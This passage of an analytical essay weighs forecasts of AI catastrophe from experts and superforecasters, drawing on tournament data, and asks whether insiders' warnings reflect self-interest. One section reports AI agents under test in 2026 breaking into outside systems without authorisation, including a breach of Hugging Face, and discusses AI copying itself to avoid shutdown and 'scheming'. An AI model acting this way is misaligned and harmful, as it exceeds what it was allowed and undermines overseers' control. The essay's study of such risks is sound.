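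There is slightly more support for another suspicion, that forecasters say AI is about twenty years away because this makes their work sound relevant and they will probably have retired before anyone can prove them wrong. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, which is a noticeable cluster. But an honest forecaster may also say "about twenty years" for something that seems possible but that nobody yet knows how to build.

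Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper concluded that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, which would mean that AI researchers have no special knowledge of when AI will arrive. But *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala had probably relied on a column recording how each person reached their prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of the options. Sixty-two predictions had that label, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts. The label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who used a model or an argument ended up among the non-experts. Rodney Brooks, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared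 in both groups.

Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. The mistake doesn't affect their test of the Maes-Garreau law, which didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. It also doesn't affect their more general reason for distrusting these forecasts, which is that experts judge best at repetitive tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, whereas someone who predicts human-level AI for 2040 has to wait until 2040 to find out.

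### Whether optimists choose to work on general AI

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the same predictions by the forecasters' profession. Researchers in general AI try to build systems as versatile as a person, while most other AI researchers work on narrower problems. The median dates below come from that paper and cover predictions made since 2000. The other columns come from Armstrong's new analysis, which he did after Grace found the error.

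| Group | Median date for human-level AI | Share expecting it in 10–25 years | Share expecting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in general AI | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

So opinion did vary with occupation, in the direction that self-selection would produce, since people who think human-level AI is close have more reason to spend a career on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap of about two decades between the two groups of AI researchers as the most that selection is likely to explain, because other factors probably contributed. For instance, people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, and researchers in general AI may have known more about their subject. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI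 so soon?* considers what pattern each explanation would leave in the data and concludes that the patterns would be much the same.

The samples were also small. The collection had 13 statements made since 2000 by researchers in general AI, 16 by other AI researchers, 6 by futurists, and 6 by everyone else. Few AI researchers worked on general AI, yet those who did made nearly half of the statements by AI researchers, so averaging published predictions gave this more optimistic group too much weight.

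This is the most direct estimate of selection among insiders, but it concerns when AI will arrive, not whether it will be dangerous. An early date may also be correct. When AI Impacts made the comparison, 2033 looked like an enthusiast's guess. It looks much less extreme now, and if human-level AI does arrive around then, an observer who moved the forecast two decades later to correct for selection will have made it less accurate.

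### The tournament of 2022

To get better forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people with different qualifications the same carefully defined questions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half experts and half superforecasters. The experts published research or worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or extinction risks in general, and about thirty of them specialised in AI. Most of the superforecasters had earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Others had done very well on a public forecasting site.

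Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at what other teams had said. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians for 2100:

| What AI causes by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
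| The human population falls below 5,000 | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The gap was similar for nuclear war, where specialists gave a 0.55% chance of extinction by 2100, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. This makes it harder to read the AI gap as a measure of how far working on AI distorts a person's judgement. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, had wondered beforehand whether experts would be more worried about everything. But he says in *#200*, a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), that the two groups' forecasts for asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes were virtually identical.

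Some of the gap over AI may therefore come from a tendency common to people who study man-made disasters, whether it results from their knowledge, self-selection or the way their work shapes their thinking. The tendency may not be peculiar to computer scientists, although Matthews's remark about computer science majors implied that it was. There were only about ten nuclear specialists, so the similarity between seven and eight is weak evidence.

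The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. Professional bias alone doesn't easily explain this, because working with computers doesn't obviously make a person overrate nuclear war. A general sense that the world is fragile would explain the pattern better, and people may have that sense before they choose a career.

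The superforecasters were also less dismissive of AI risk than their 0.38% forecast suggests. The organisers asked everyone how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different extinction risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. Asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear war first and AI second. Apparently they thought AI was neglected as well as fairly dangerous.

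### Two selected groups

According to the tournament report, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists had been discussing AI risk for years, so the experts were not a random sample of people who understand AI or nuclear weapons. The Institute acknowledged that they were not representative.

The experts who stayed in the tournament may also have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone. A reader of the announcement suspected this after noting that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Forecasting tournaments are a normal pastime for superforecasters, but spending months debating the end of the world with strangers is an unusual choice for a professor. To check this explanation, he proposed giving all the participants personality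 tests and recruiting academics from unrelated fields to see whether they became worried too.

People who cite superforecasters against worried experts often forget that superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned their reputation on questions about elections, prices and protests, mostly over periods of up to two years. On such questions, betting that things will stay roughly the same is usually a good strategy. A competition built from them will reward people who have that habit, whether or not they could recognise a rare case of drastic change, and this would be a professional bias of forecasters. Worried people may also have left the group, because a superforecaster who became convinced that AI was likely to cause a catastrophe might well have gone to work on AI safety. That would lower the average risk estimate among those who remained.

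The best forecasters may not be the least worried about AI. Another reader named the forecasting group Samotsvety, the forecasting site Metaculus and, less certainly, Peter Wildeford as having outstanding recent results, and observed that all three put AI risk higher than the average superforecaster did. He admitted that the sample was very small, that the people involved might influence one another, and that he had noticed the pattern partly because he was worried himself.

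Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 until then, so the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring. They asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. In both groups, people with high scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The median estimate was 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% among all the AI experts.

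The experts who were best at guessing what other people would say were the least alarmed, but this is weak support for scepticism because the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters beat experts at this task only because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters would say. The two groups were equally good at guessing what experts would say. Superforecasters are a small circle who have talked to each other a great deal, so their advantage may show only that they know each other's views.

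### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI. Three of the questions were about language models' scores on standard tests, and another was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. That happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

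| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Likelihood ratios give some idea of how strongly these results favour the experts' view of AI progress. On the MATH question, the experts gave the actual outcome 21.4/9.3 = 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The ratios for the other questions are 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. The four outcomes aren't independent, because they all resulted from the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, therefore overstates the evidence. If the outcomes amount to one surprise,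 the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only two to four.

The experts may also have been less wrong than the superforecasters about AI because they tend to expect technology to advance quickly. In climate technology, the experts again expected more progress than the superforecasters, but their forecasts were less accurate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

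Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, the individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

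The Institute then checked whether people who had made accurate short-range forecasts were more or less worried about the long run. The correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero for AI and for the other dangers, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. This record therefore doesn't support sceptics who say worried people are poor judges of the near future, or worried people who say accurate forecasters agree with them.

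Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that participants who felt strongly that AI was dangerous made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range estimates of AI risk. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong.

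The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of this. A person who thinks the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet has no reason to make unusual predictions about 2024. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants most and least worried about AI hardly differed on the short-range questions, and that those questions have little to do with how society will handle AI over fifty or a hundred years. The mistake about other people's opinions is harder to excuse. Someone who overestimates how much others share her fears has misjudged her evidence, whether or not AI is dangerous. If she then treats their supposed agreement as support for her view, she thinks it has more support than it does.

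### The experts' panel in 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters about the future of AI. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a round from the spring of 2026. That round used a demanding definition of AGI: AI that outperforms all but the best tenth of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

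In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected advanced AI in 2046 and the superforecasters expected it in 2060. The definitions and participants have since changed, so these dates aren't directly comparable with the newer ones. But the superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than the experts do.

The Institute also concluded in 2026 that, judging by recent results on benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do), its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This finding and the 2022 results count against the claim that insiders overrate their own technology. Some insiders did overrate it in the past, when they predicted human-level AI by dates that have now passed, but experts have underrated it on the questions that forecasters have been able to check since 2022. A critic can still object that passing tests is easier than doing a job, and that experts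 who underestimate test scores might overestimate what AI will do outside a laboratory.

### Why accuracy about capabilities does not settle the danger

Even if the experts continue to be more accurate than superforecasters about what AI can do, that is only a limited reason to trust their 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%, as a question asked after the tournament shows. The organisers asked some of the participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070 and estimate the probability of human extinction. The medians below come only from people who answered these later questions, so they differ slightly from the earlier ones.

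| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The superforecasters' estimate of the risk was low partly because they doubted that AGI would arrive in time. If they had become certain that it would arrive by 2070, consistency would have required them to raise their estimate more than fourfold, so their errors about AI progress do matter. But their new estimate would still have been only about 1%, half of what the experts estimated without assuming AGI by 2070. The rest of the disagreement was about what happens after people build AGI, and test scores aren't direct evidence about that.

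The table also shows that the gap between experts and superforecasters depends on the period considered. Given AGI by 2070, the experts' estimate is six times the superforecasters' by 2100, but little more than twice as high by 2200. The sceptics in the later adversarial collaboration also expected most of the danger to come after 2100.

An engineer who correctly predicts how fast next year's cars will go has shown that she understands engines, but not that she can predict road deaths, which also depend on brakes, driving lessons, speed limits and drunk driving. Similarly, the harm AI does will depend partly on whether researchers learn to control the goals of very capable systems, whether companies use what they learn, and whether governments require them to. Karger thinks it is "completely wishful thinking" to expect questions that are settled within two years to show who was right about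 the long run. He notes that thousands of economists still disagree about why some countries grew richer in the past, even though they know what happened.

A few more years without a catastrophe will not settle the matter either. In 2022 the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030 at 0.02%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.0001%. If humanity survives to 2030, the likelihood ratio in the superforecasters' favour will be 0.999999/0.9998, or about 1.0002. Survival to 2050 would favour them by a factor of only about 1.01, because the experts' estimate for that date was 1.1%. The absence of a catastrophe by 2030 would therefore be almost no evidence against people who worry about AI risk, except those who predicted one by then.

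Some results in 2030 will be more informative about capabilities. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have made another large error in the same direction, but they could still reasonably say that AGI has arrived and hasn't killed anyone.

### AI agents that went outside their tests

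Short of a catastrophe, the best evidence about the danger would be an event that both sides had discussed beforehand and that one side had thought much more likely than the other. Participants in the adversarial collaboration discussed one candidate, a finding that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance before 2030. If it happened, they said, their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

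In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing got into outside computer systems without authorisation more than once. (An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own, such as running programs or sending messages.) These incidents differ from the finding the sceptics had described, because an agent that gets into someone else's computer has shown one dangerous ability but may be unable to keep itself running once people try to stop it.

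Even so, a sceptic who had thought such a finding very unlikely should now think it less unlikely. The sceptics' own numbers show how much that would change their view. If the finding would put the risk at 1%, and its probability was 1%, then their estimate without it must have been about 0.09%, since the two have to average 0.1%. Suppose that the incidents persuade a sceptic that the chance of the finding before 2030 is 20% and not 1%. Her estimate of the risk becomes

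0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.09% = 0.27%.

Her estimate has nearly tripled but is still far below the concerned group's 20%. She can take the incidents seriously and remain a sceptic. That would be consistent with the position she described in advance, though worried people may find it exasperating.

If a worried person was already almost certain that AI agents would do this sort of thing by 2026, the incidents should hardly raise her estimate of the risk. They do give her a better forecasting record than someone who said it wouldn't happen, provided that she made her prediction clearly and in advance.

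Some AI researchers replied to Gates that people would be supervising an advanced system. The incidents count most against that reply, because the agents did things nobody had authorised even during tests, when one would expect developers to supervise them closely. A sceptic can answer that badly secured tests are an ordinary engineering failure, that engineers learn from such failures, and that an agent using forbidden means to complete its assigned task is not trying to take over anything. Worried people would respond that a much more capable agent with the same tendency could do far more damage before anybody noticed. Deciding between these views would require knowing how the agents' behaviour changes as developers strengthen both the agents and the safeguards.

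Suspicion about motives is less useful here than with the warnings Andrew Ng dismissed as publicity, because when an agent enters an outside system, the system's owner can check their own records without trusting the company that built the agent.

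## What careers, money and changes of mind show about motives

Matthews's remark about computer science majors implied that worrying about AI serves the people who do it, because it makes their own work the most important in the world. Their careers give some evidence about this, since there is often a record of what they did before they became worried, what they gave up and what they gained. Wiblin replied to Matthews in 2015 that most early believers were not computer scientists, that the belief made people despair more than feel like heroes, and that believers had other causes they could have served. His evidence was mostly his own experience and that of people he knew.

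### Who worried first

Wiblin recalled that mathematicians, philosophers and people working across several fields were the first to worry about AI risk, and that computer scientists were rather slow to accept the concern. He was studying genetics and economics when he began to worry. He gave no count, but some of the best-known names fit this pattern. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Bostrom, a philosopher, popularised his paperclip thought experiment in a 2003 paper. Yudkowsky is a partial exception, because he wanted to build AI before he turned to making it safe.

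There is better evidence that AI researchers resisted the idea of AI risk. Conitzer saw this in 2016, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics considered such worries "very fringe" until quite recently. If working with computers were enough to make people worry about AI, AI researchers should have been among the first to worry.

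However, Matthews was describing the people at a conference in 2015, and programmers may find an idea especially attractive even if philosophers thought of it. Wiblin's claim counts against the suspicion that computer scientists invented the danger to make themselves important, but it doesn't explain why so many of them later took up the idea.

### Despair and importance

In the early days, according to Wiblin, worried people could see no clear way to solve the problem and mostly thought they weren't qualified to work on it. Many became anxious and despondent. Bengio later described something similar. He told TIME that it was "very challenging psychologically" to realise that work he had thought would benefit humanity might be catastrophic. In Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that he would really like to be convinced there is no need to worry. (He denies telling the BBC,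 as one of its headlines had it, that he felt "lost" over his life's work.)

One former believer gives the opposite account. This person had trained in mathematics and computer science and had considered working in AI safety, but later decided that their belief had come mostly from biased thinking. As they saw it, mathematics and computing already offered wealth, enjoyment, respect and power, and AI risk added the only thing missing, which was cosmic significance.

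The former believer blamed two other biases. One came from language. If you call a car "self-driving", you imagine a driver with intentions, but if you call it "pre-driven", you imagine a machine following its manufacturer's rules. This person found no argument for AI risk convincing after rewording it this way. The other bias was anchoring, or staying too close to the first number that comes to mind. People write the number of possible future lives as a power of ten but write probabilities as percentages, so a very small probability takes a long row of zeros and looks absurd, and they choose one that is too large.

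The confession about significance is more persuasive than the other two points. The translation suits programs whose engineers wrote every rule, but researchers train modern AI systems on data. And a report that a program broke into another company's servers while trying to raise its test score is alarming even if it doesn't mention intentions. On anchoring, the former believer suggested that AI safety work has a chance below 10^−50 of being effective. Even with the 10^52 future lives that people cited at the 2015 conference, the work would then save fewer than 100 lives in expectation. But putting the chance that low requires extraordinary confidence, and the former believer called the argument for it a rough draft.

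A person can feel both despair and importance, so both accounts may be accurate. The balance between the two feelings has probably shifted since 2015, when there were few jobs for people worried about AI risk. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years, and that getting in is now almost as hard as getting into Harvard. A worried student today can aim for a prestigious career, so Wiblin's claim about despair is less convincing for recent recruits than for the people he knew.

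### Other causes and better pay

Wiblin also said that almost everyone he knew who was especially worried about AI had first expected to work on something else, such as poverty or factory farming. They didn't need AI risk to feel useful. This is good evidence about his friends, who were mostly already looking for ways to do good, but we can't infer much from it about programmers who took no interest in charity until they heard about AI.

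Wiblin's post also records a point from Jeff Kaufman, another effective altruist, that the money in computing was in profit-making companies, not AI research. A computer scientist who wanted profit and glory would have done better to believe that the best way to save the world was to earn a high salary and donate some of it. The anonymous respondent who joked about tubers complained that this belief is convenient too.

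Kaufman's point is much weaker now because AI companies pay researchers so well. According to Transformer, the average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Someone can now worry about AI, do research on it and become rich in the same job. People who work on AI safety at a university or charity still usually give up money to do it.

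### Why it matters what a statement costs

People tend to believe a statement more readily if it harms the person making it. American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true.

The earlier example of the researcher shows how much difference this makes. The numbers and the starting belief of 5% are the same, but now suppose that half of all researchers say whatever suits their interests when they have any at stake, and the other half say what they think.

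| What would suit the researcher | Your belief if she says she is concerned | Your belief if she says she isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Neither | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Calm | 9.5% | 4.2% |

If a researcher worries about AI risk when it would be in her interest not to, her view deserves as much weight as that of someone with nothing at stake, but no more. Her sacrifice shows that she is sincere, but sincere researchers are still often wrong. One argument for giving her view more weight is that people may accept a loss only when they have unusually strong evidence, but they may also accept one because they are unusually sure of themselves.

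To use the table, you also have to know what would suit her. Salary and shares are the easiest interests to identify, but she may care more about her reputation, her friends' approval or the feeling that her work matters.

### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Three of the best-known insiders who worry about AI risk built their careers in the field before they became concerned. Stuart Russell was already an established professor of AI when, by Carey's account, he came to take the danger seriously during a sabbatical. In 2016 he founded a centre at Berkeley to study how to keep AI compatible with human interests.

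Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton had believed general AI was decades away but had begun to think it was closer. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

Bengio changed his mind at about the same time, after a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT. In August 2023, he wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that for most of his career he hadn't thought about harmful uses of his research, because its results seemed so far from human abilities. He now thought he had been "wrong and short-sighted" and had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of AI.

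The kind of self-selection in the numerical model can't explain these cases, because none of the three went into AI out of fear of it. Professional habit doesn't explain them well either. Hinton and Bengio had worked in the field for decades, so if the work produced alarm, it should have done so earlier. They changed their minds within months of seeing a large advance in what AI could do, which suggests they were responding to it. They may also have influenced each other, since they had been colleagues for many years.

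It is harder to say what they lost by becoming concerned. Admitting that your life's work may be a disaster is presumably painful, and all three had reputations that depended on AI being a good thing. But Hinton was 75 when he left Google and had little career left to protect. Bengio gained a political role, and in October 2024 he became chair of a European Commission working group on rules for general-purpose AI. He and Hinton were already famous, so they needed attention less than a young researcher would, but none of the three made a sacrifice large enough to prove that he had no selfish reason to speak.

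### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI systems may speed up their own development until nobody can understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to create the technical and political tools for slowing development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

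The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day in *Pacing the Frontier* contains 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. About three quarters of the signatories therefore worked for a company that agreed with them, and they probably gave up very little by signing. They also weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

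The 62 signatures from Meta are more informative. On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that what rival companies say about AI is "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta's chief scientist and dozens of his colleagues had just signed a warning that their boss evidently disliked. They were a very small part of Meta's workforce, though, so the letter doesn't show that concern is common there.

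The AI Daily Brief found that critics often accused the signatories of showing off their virtue. That accusation doesn't fit the 267 people who signed anonymously, since they got no public credit. Some may have been afraid of their employers, and others may have wanted to avoid publicity.

An even more common criticism was that these people could stop building AI without the government's help. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. The usual reply is that a company that slowed down alone would only lose ground to less careful rivals. That may be true, but then a frightened executive and one pretending to be frightened would both keep building and ask the government to restrain everybody, so outsiders can't tell them apart by watching them build.

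A company that accepted a loss its rivals didn't share would provide better evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a company whose agents have just attacked another firm has legal and commercial reasons to pause, whatever its executives think about extinction.

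### Researchers who resigned

Some employees have given up money, or been prepared to. Daniel Kokotajlo left his job as a governance researcher at OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. Departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing all the shares they had already earned, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Kokotajlo refused to sign. TIME puts the value of the shares he stood to lose at about $2 million, and he estimated that they made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take shares from people who declined to sign, but Kokotajlo had already refused, expecting to lose his.

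This is a strong case of someone speaking against his financial interest. It also shows that OpenAI had been paying departing employees to keep quiet, so probably fewer former employees criticised it publicly than wanted to. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2024) reported Kokotajlo's claim that nearly half of the staff who worked on long-term risks had left within a few months. His figure doesn't show how many of them left because they were afraid of these risks.

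In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he would have received his first shares two months later. He told Axios he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Those shares could rise if warnings of extinction like his advertise the whole industry, or fall if such warnings lead to strict regulation. But he would hardly have left Anthropic when he did if he cared mainly about money.

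Fame is another possible motive, since Coxon's announcement had over 115 million views within two days. But he had little reason to expect that many. Mrinank Sharma's announcement of a similar resignation from Anthropic in February got about a million views in its first 48 hours, and Jan Leike's post got 6.1 million when he left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

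Resigning over safety doesn't always mean giving up a good salary; Leike, for example, now works at Anthropic. People who leave after years in a job may also take valuable shares with them. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that shares he cannot yet sell make up a "huge proportion" of his wealth. Those who stay can also have a lot of money at stake, but Ho suspects that most of his former colleagues don't think much about their shares. If he is right, financial interest may affect what they say less than outsiders assume.

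### What companies gain from warnings

Critics of AI companies argue that warnings serve the companies in two ways, by advertising their products and by inviting rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Transformer describes the advertising as "safety-washing", in which executives say that AI could be catastrophic, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build it before someone worse does. Unlike tobacco companies, which denied that their product was dangerous, an AI company can use the danger as a reason to build it first.

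Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, argue that prominent figures in Silicon Valley promote alarmist claims about what AI can do, and that these claims bring them attention, political power and venture capital. They suggest that extinction may be a "wishful worry", a problem people would rather have than the ones they actually face. But their list of such figures includes Marc Andreessen, who thinks fear of AI is a cult. If he attracts the same money and influence, then the claim that AI will be powerful is presumably enough to persuade investors, without a warning that it may kill them.

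There is also evidence that companies don't want all their employees' warnings published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. A former OpenAI researcher said the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its drawbacks. Perhaps a vague warning about future systems helps a company, while a specific finding about a product it already sells hurts it. If so, critics who suspect a marketing motive should discount the specific findings less.

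The strength of the charge about regulation depends on which rules a person supports. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips for China the day before the employees' letter. Large companies can afford tests more easily than small ones, so Anthropic could benefit from such rules. But people who fear a catastrophe would want testing too, and Anthropic's profiting from the tests would not show that they were unnecessary. The charge fits OpenAI less well. Axios lists it among the companies that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had rallied that same week to sign a letter in favour of open models, which anyone can download and run. A company trying to shut out smaller competitors would have little reason to sign such a letter.

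### Money and friendship in AI safety

Grants and jobs give AI safety researchers a more direct interest in the danger being taken seriously. Scott Alexander estimated in 2015 that the whole field had less than $5 million a year. According to Transformer, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has alone given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Many of these groups would have to close if their donors stopped worrying about AI risk. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which makes Transformer's criticism of the field more credible, though a funder may also like to be seen paying for criticism.

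This money can't explain why anyone became concerned in 2005, when there was hardly any of it. It may explain why people stay, or why those who become less worried don't say so. In 2022 a foundation attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave large sums to AI safety and related causes, then collapsed within a year when FTX went bankrupt. Most of the people it had funded kept working on the subject, but they had other possible donors, so this is only slight evidence that they cared about more than the money.

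Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety field forms and maintains its beliefs. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, they looked at four activities: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They describe a typical path on which a computer science student joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, gets a job at an AI company and reads the community's papers in the evenings. By the end, nearly everything this student knows about AI risk comes from people who are already worried about it.

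Learning from insiders doesn't by itself make a belief false, since medical students learn medicine almost entirely from doctors. But doctors have to show that their treatments work on patients, while AI safety researchers have much less chance to find out whether they are wrong about extinction. They also tend to avoid outside reviewers. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning journals and conferences, one reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

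According to Transformer, many of these researchers live with, date and get funding from one another. It cites a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted the animals to succeed and were too quick to interpret their behaviour as language. Researchers who worry about AI may be just as quick to interpret a system's odd behaviour as scheming. The critics who make this comparison still think that scheming deserves serious study, and they want stricter experiments.

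These connections also matter to the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who said that a finding by METR could make them worry more. Several of METR's researchers came from leading AI companies, and METR has also hired people from Coefficient Giving and related organisations. If METR reports that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down, a sceptic may reasonably want someone without these connections to repeat the test.

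### Sceptics who gain from fast development

Huang's company sells the chips that AI companies need, so he would lose a great deal if governments slowed those companies down. In July 2026 he argued that open models give American programmers and cybersecurity experts better tools. Four days later Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was spending heavily on AI, argued that making powerful AI widely available would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Both men may be right, but they were defending policies that would suit their companies. In the example above, a person's calm lowers your belief from 5% to only 4.2% if being calm suits their interests, but to 2.9% if they have nothing at stake.

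Neither of them needs to be lying. People can easily come to believe what is good for their business, and the same is true of the head of a charity that studies AI risk.

Sceptics with no such interest deserve more attention than they get. The former believer who gave up a plan to work on AI safety also gave up the hope of cosmic significance, which they had badly wanted. This too was a change of mind against self-interest, although the person lost no shares.

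### Which changes of mind become news

That confession appeared on a web forum, while The New York Times reported Hinton's departure. A famous scientist who says his life's work may kill everyone is much more newsworthy than an unknown mathematician who stops worrying, so the cases people hear about are a poor guide to which way opinion is moving.

Suppose that in one year 200 AI researchers become worried about AI risk and another 200 stop worrying. If journalists report one in ten of the first group and one in two hundred of the second, the public hears about 20 people who became worried and one who stopped, even though the number of worried researchers hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, but anyone who cites famous converts as evidence of a trend is assuming that the real imbalance in reporting is small.

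Resignations are even more one-sided as evidence. An employee who decides that AI is too dangerous to build may leave and explain why, while one who decides that the danger is exaggerated keeps working and has nothing to announce. Even if far more employees became less worried than became more worried, nearly all the resignations over AI risk would come from the worried ones.

The size of the audience isn't evidence either. Lichtenberg attributes the reach of Coxon's post largely to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres that spring and were readier to believe the worst of AI companies. He also mentions the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's hundred million views don't make him more likely to be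 right than Sharma.

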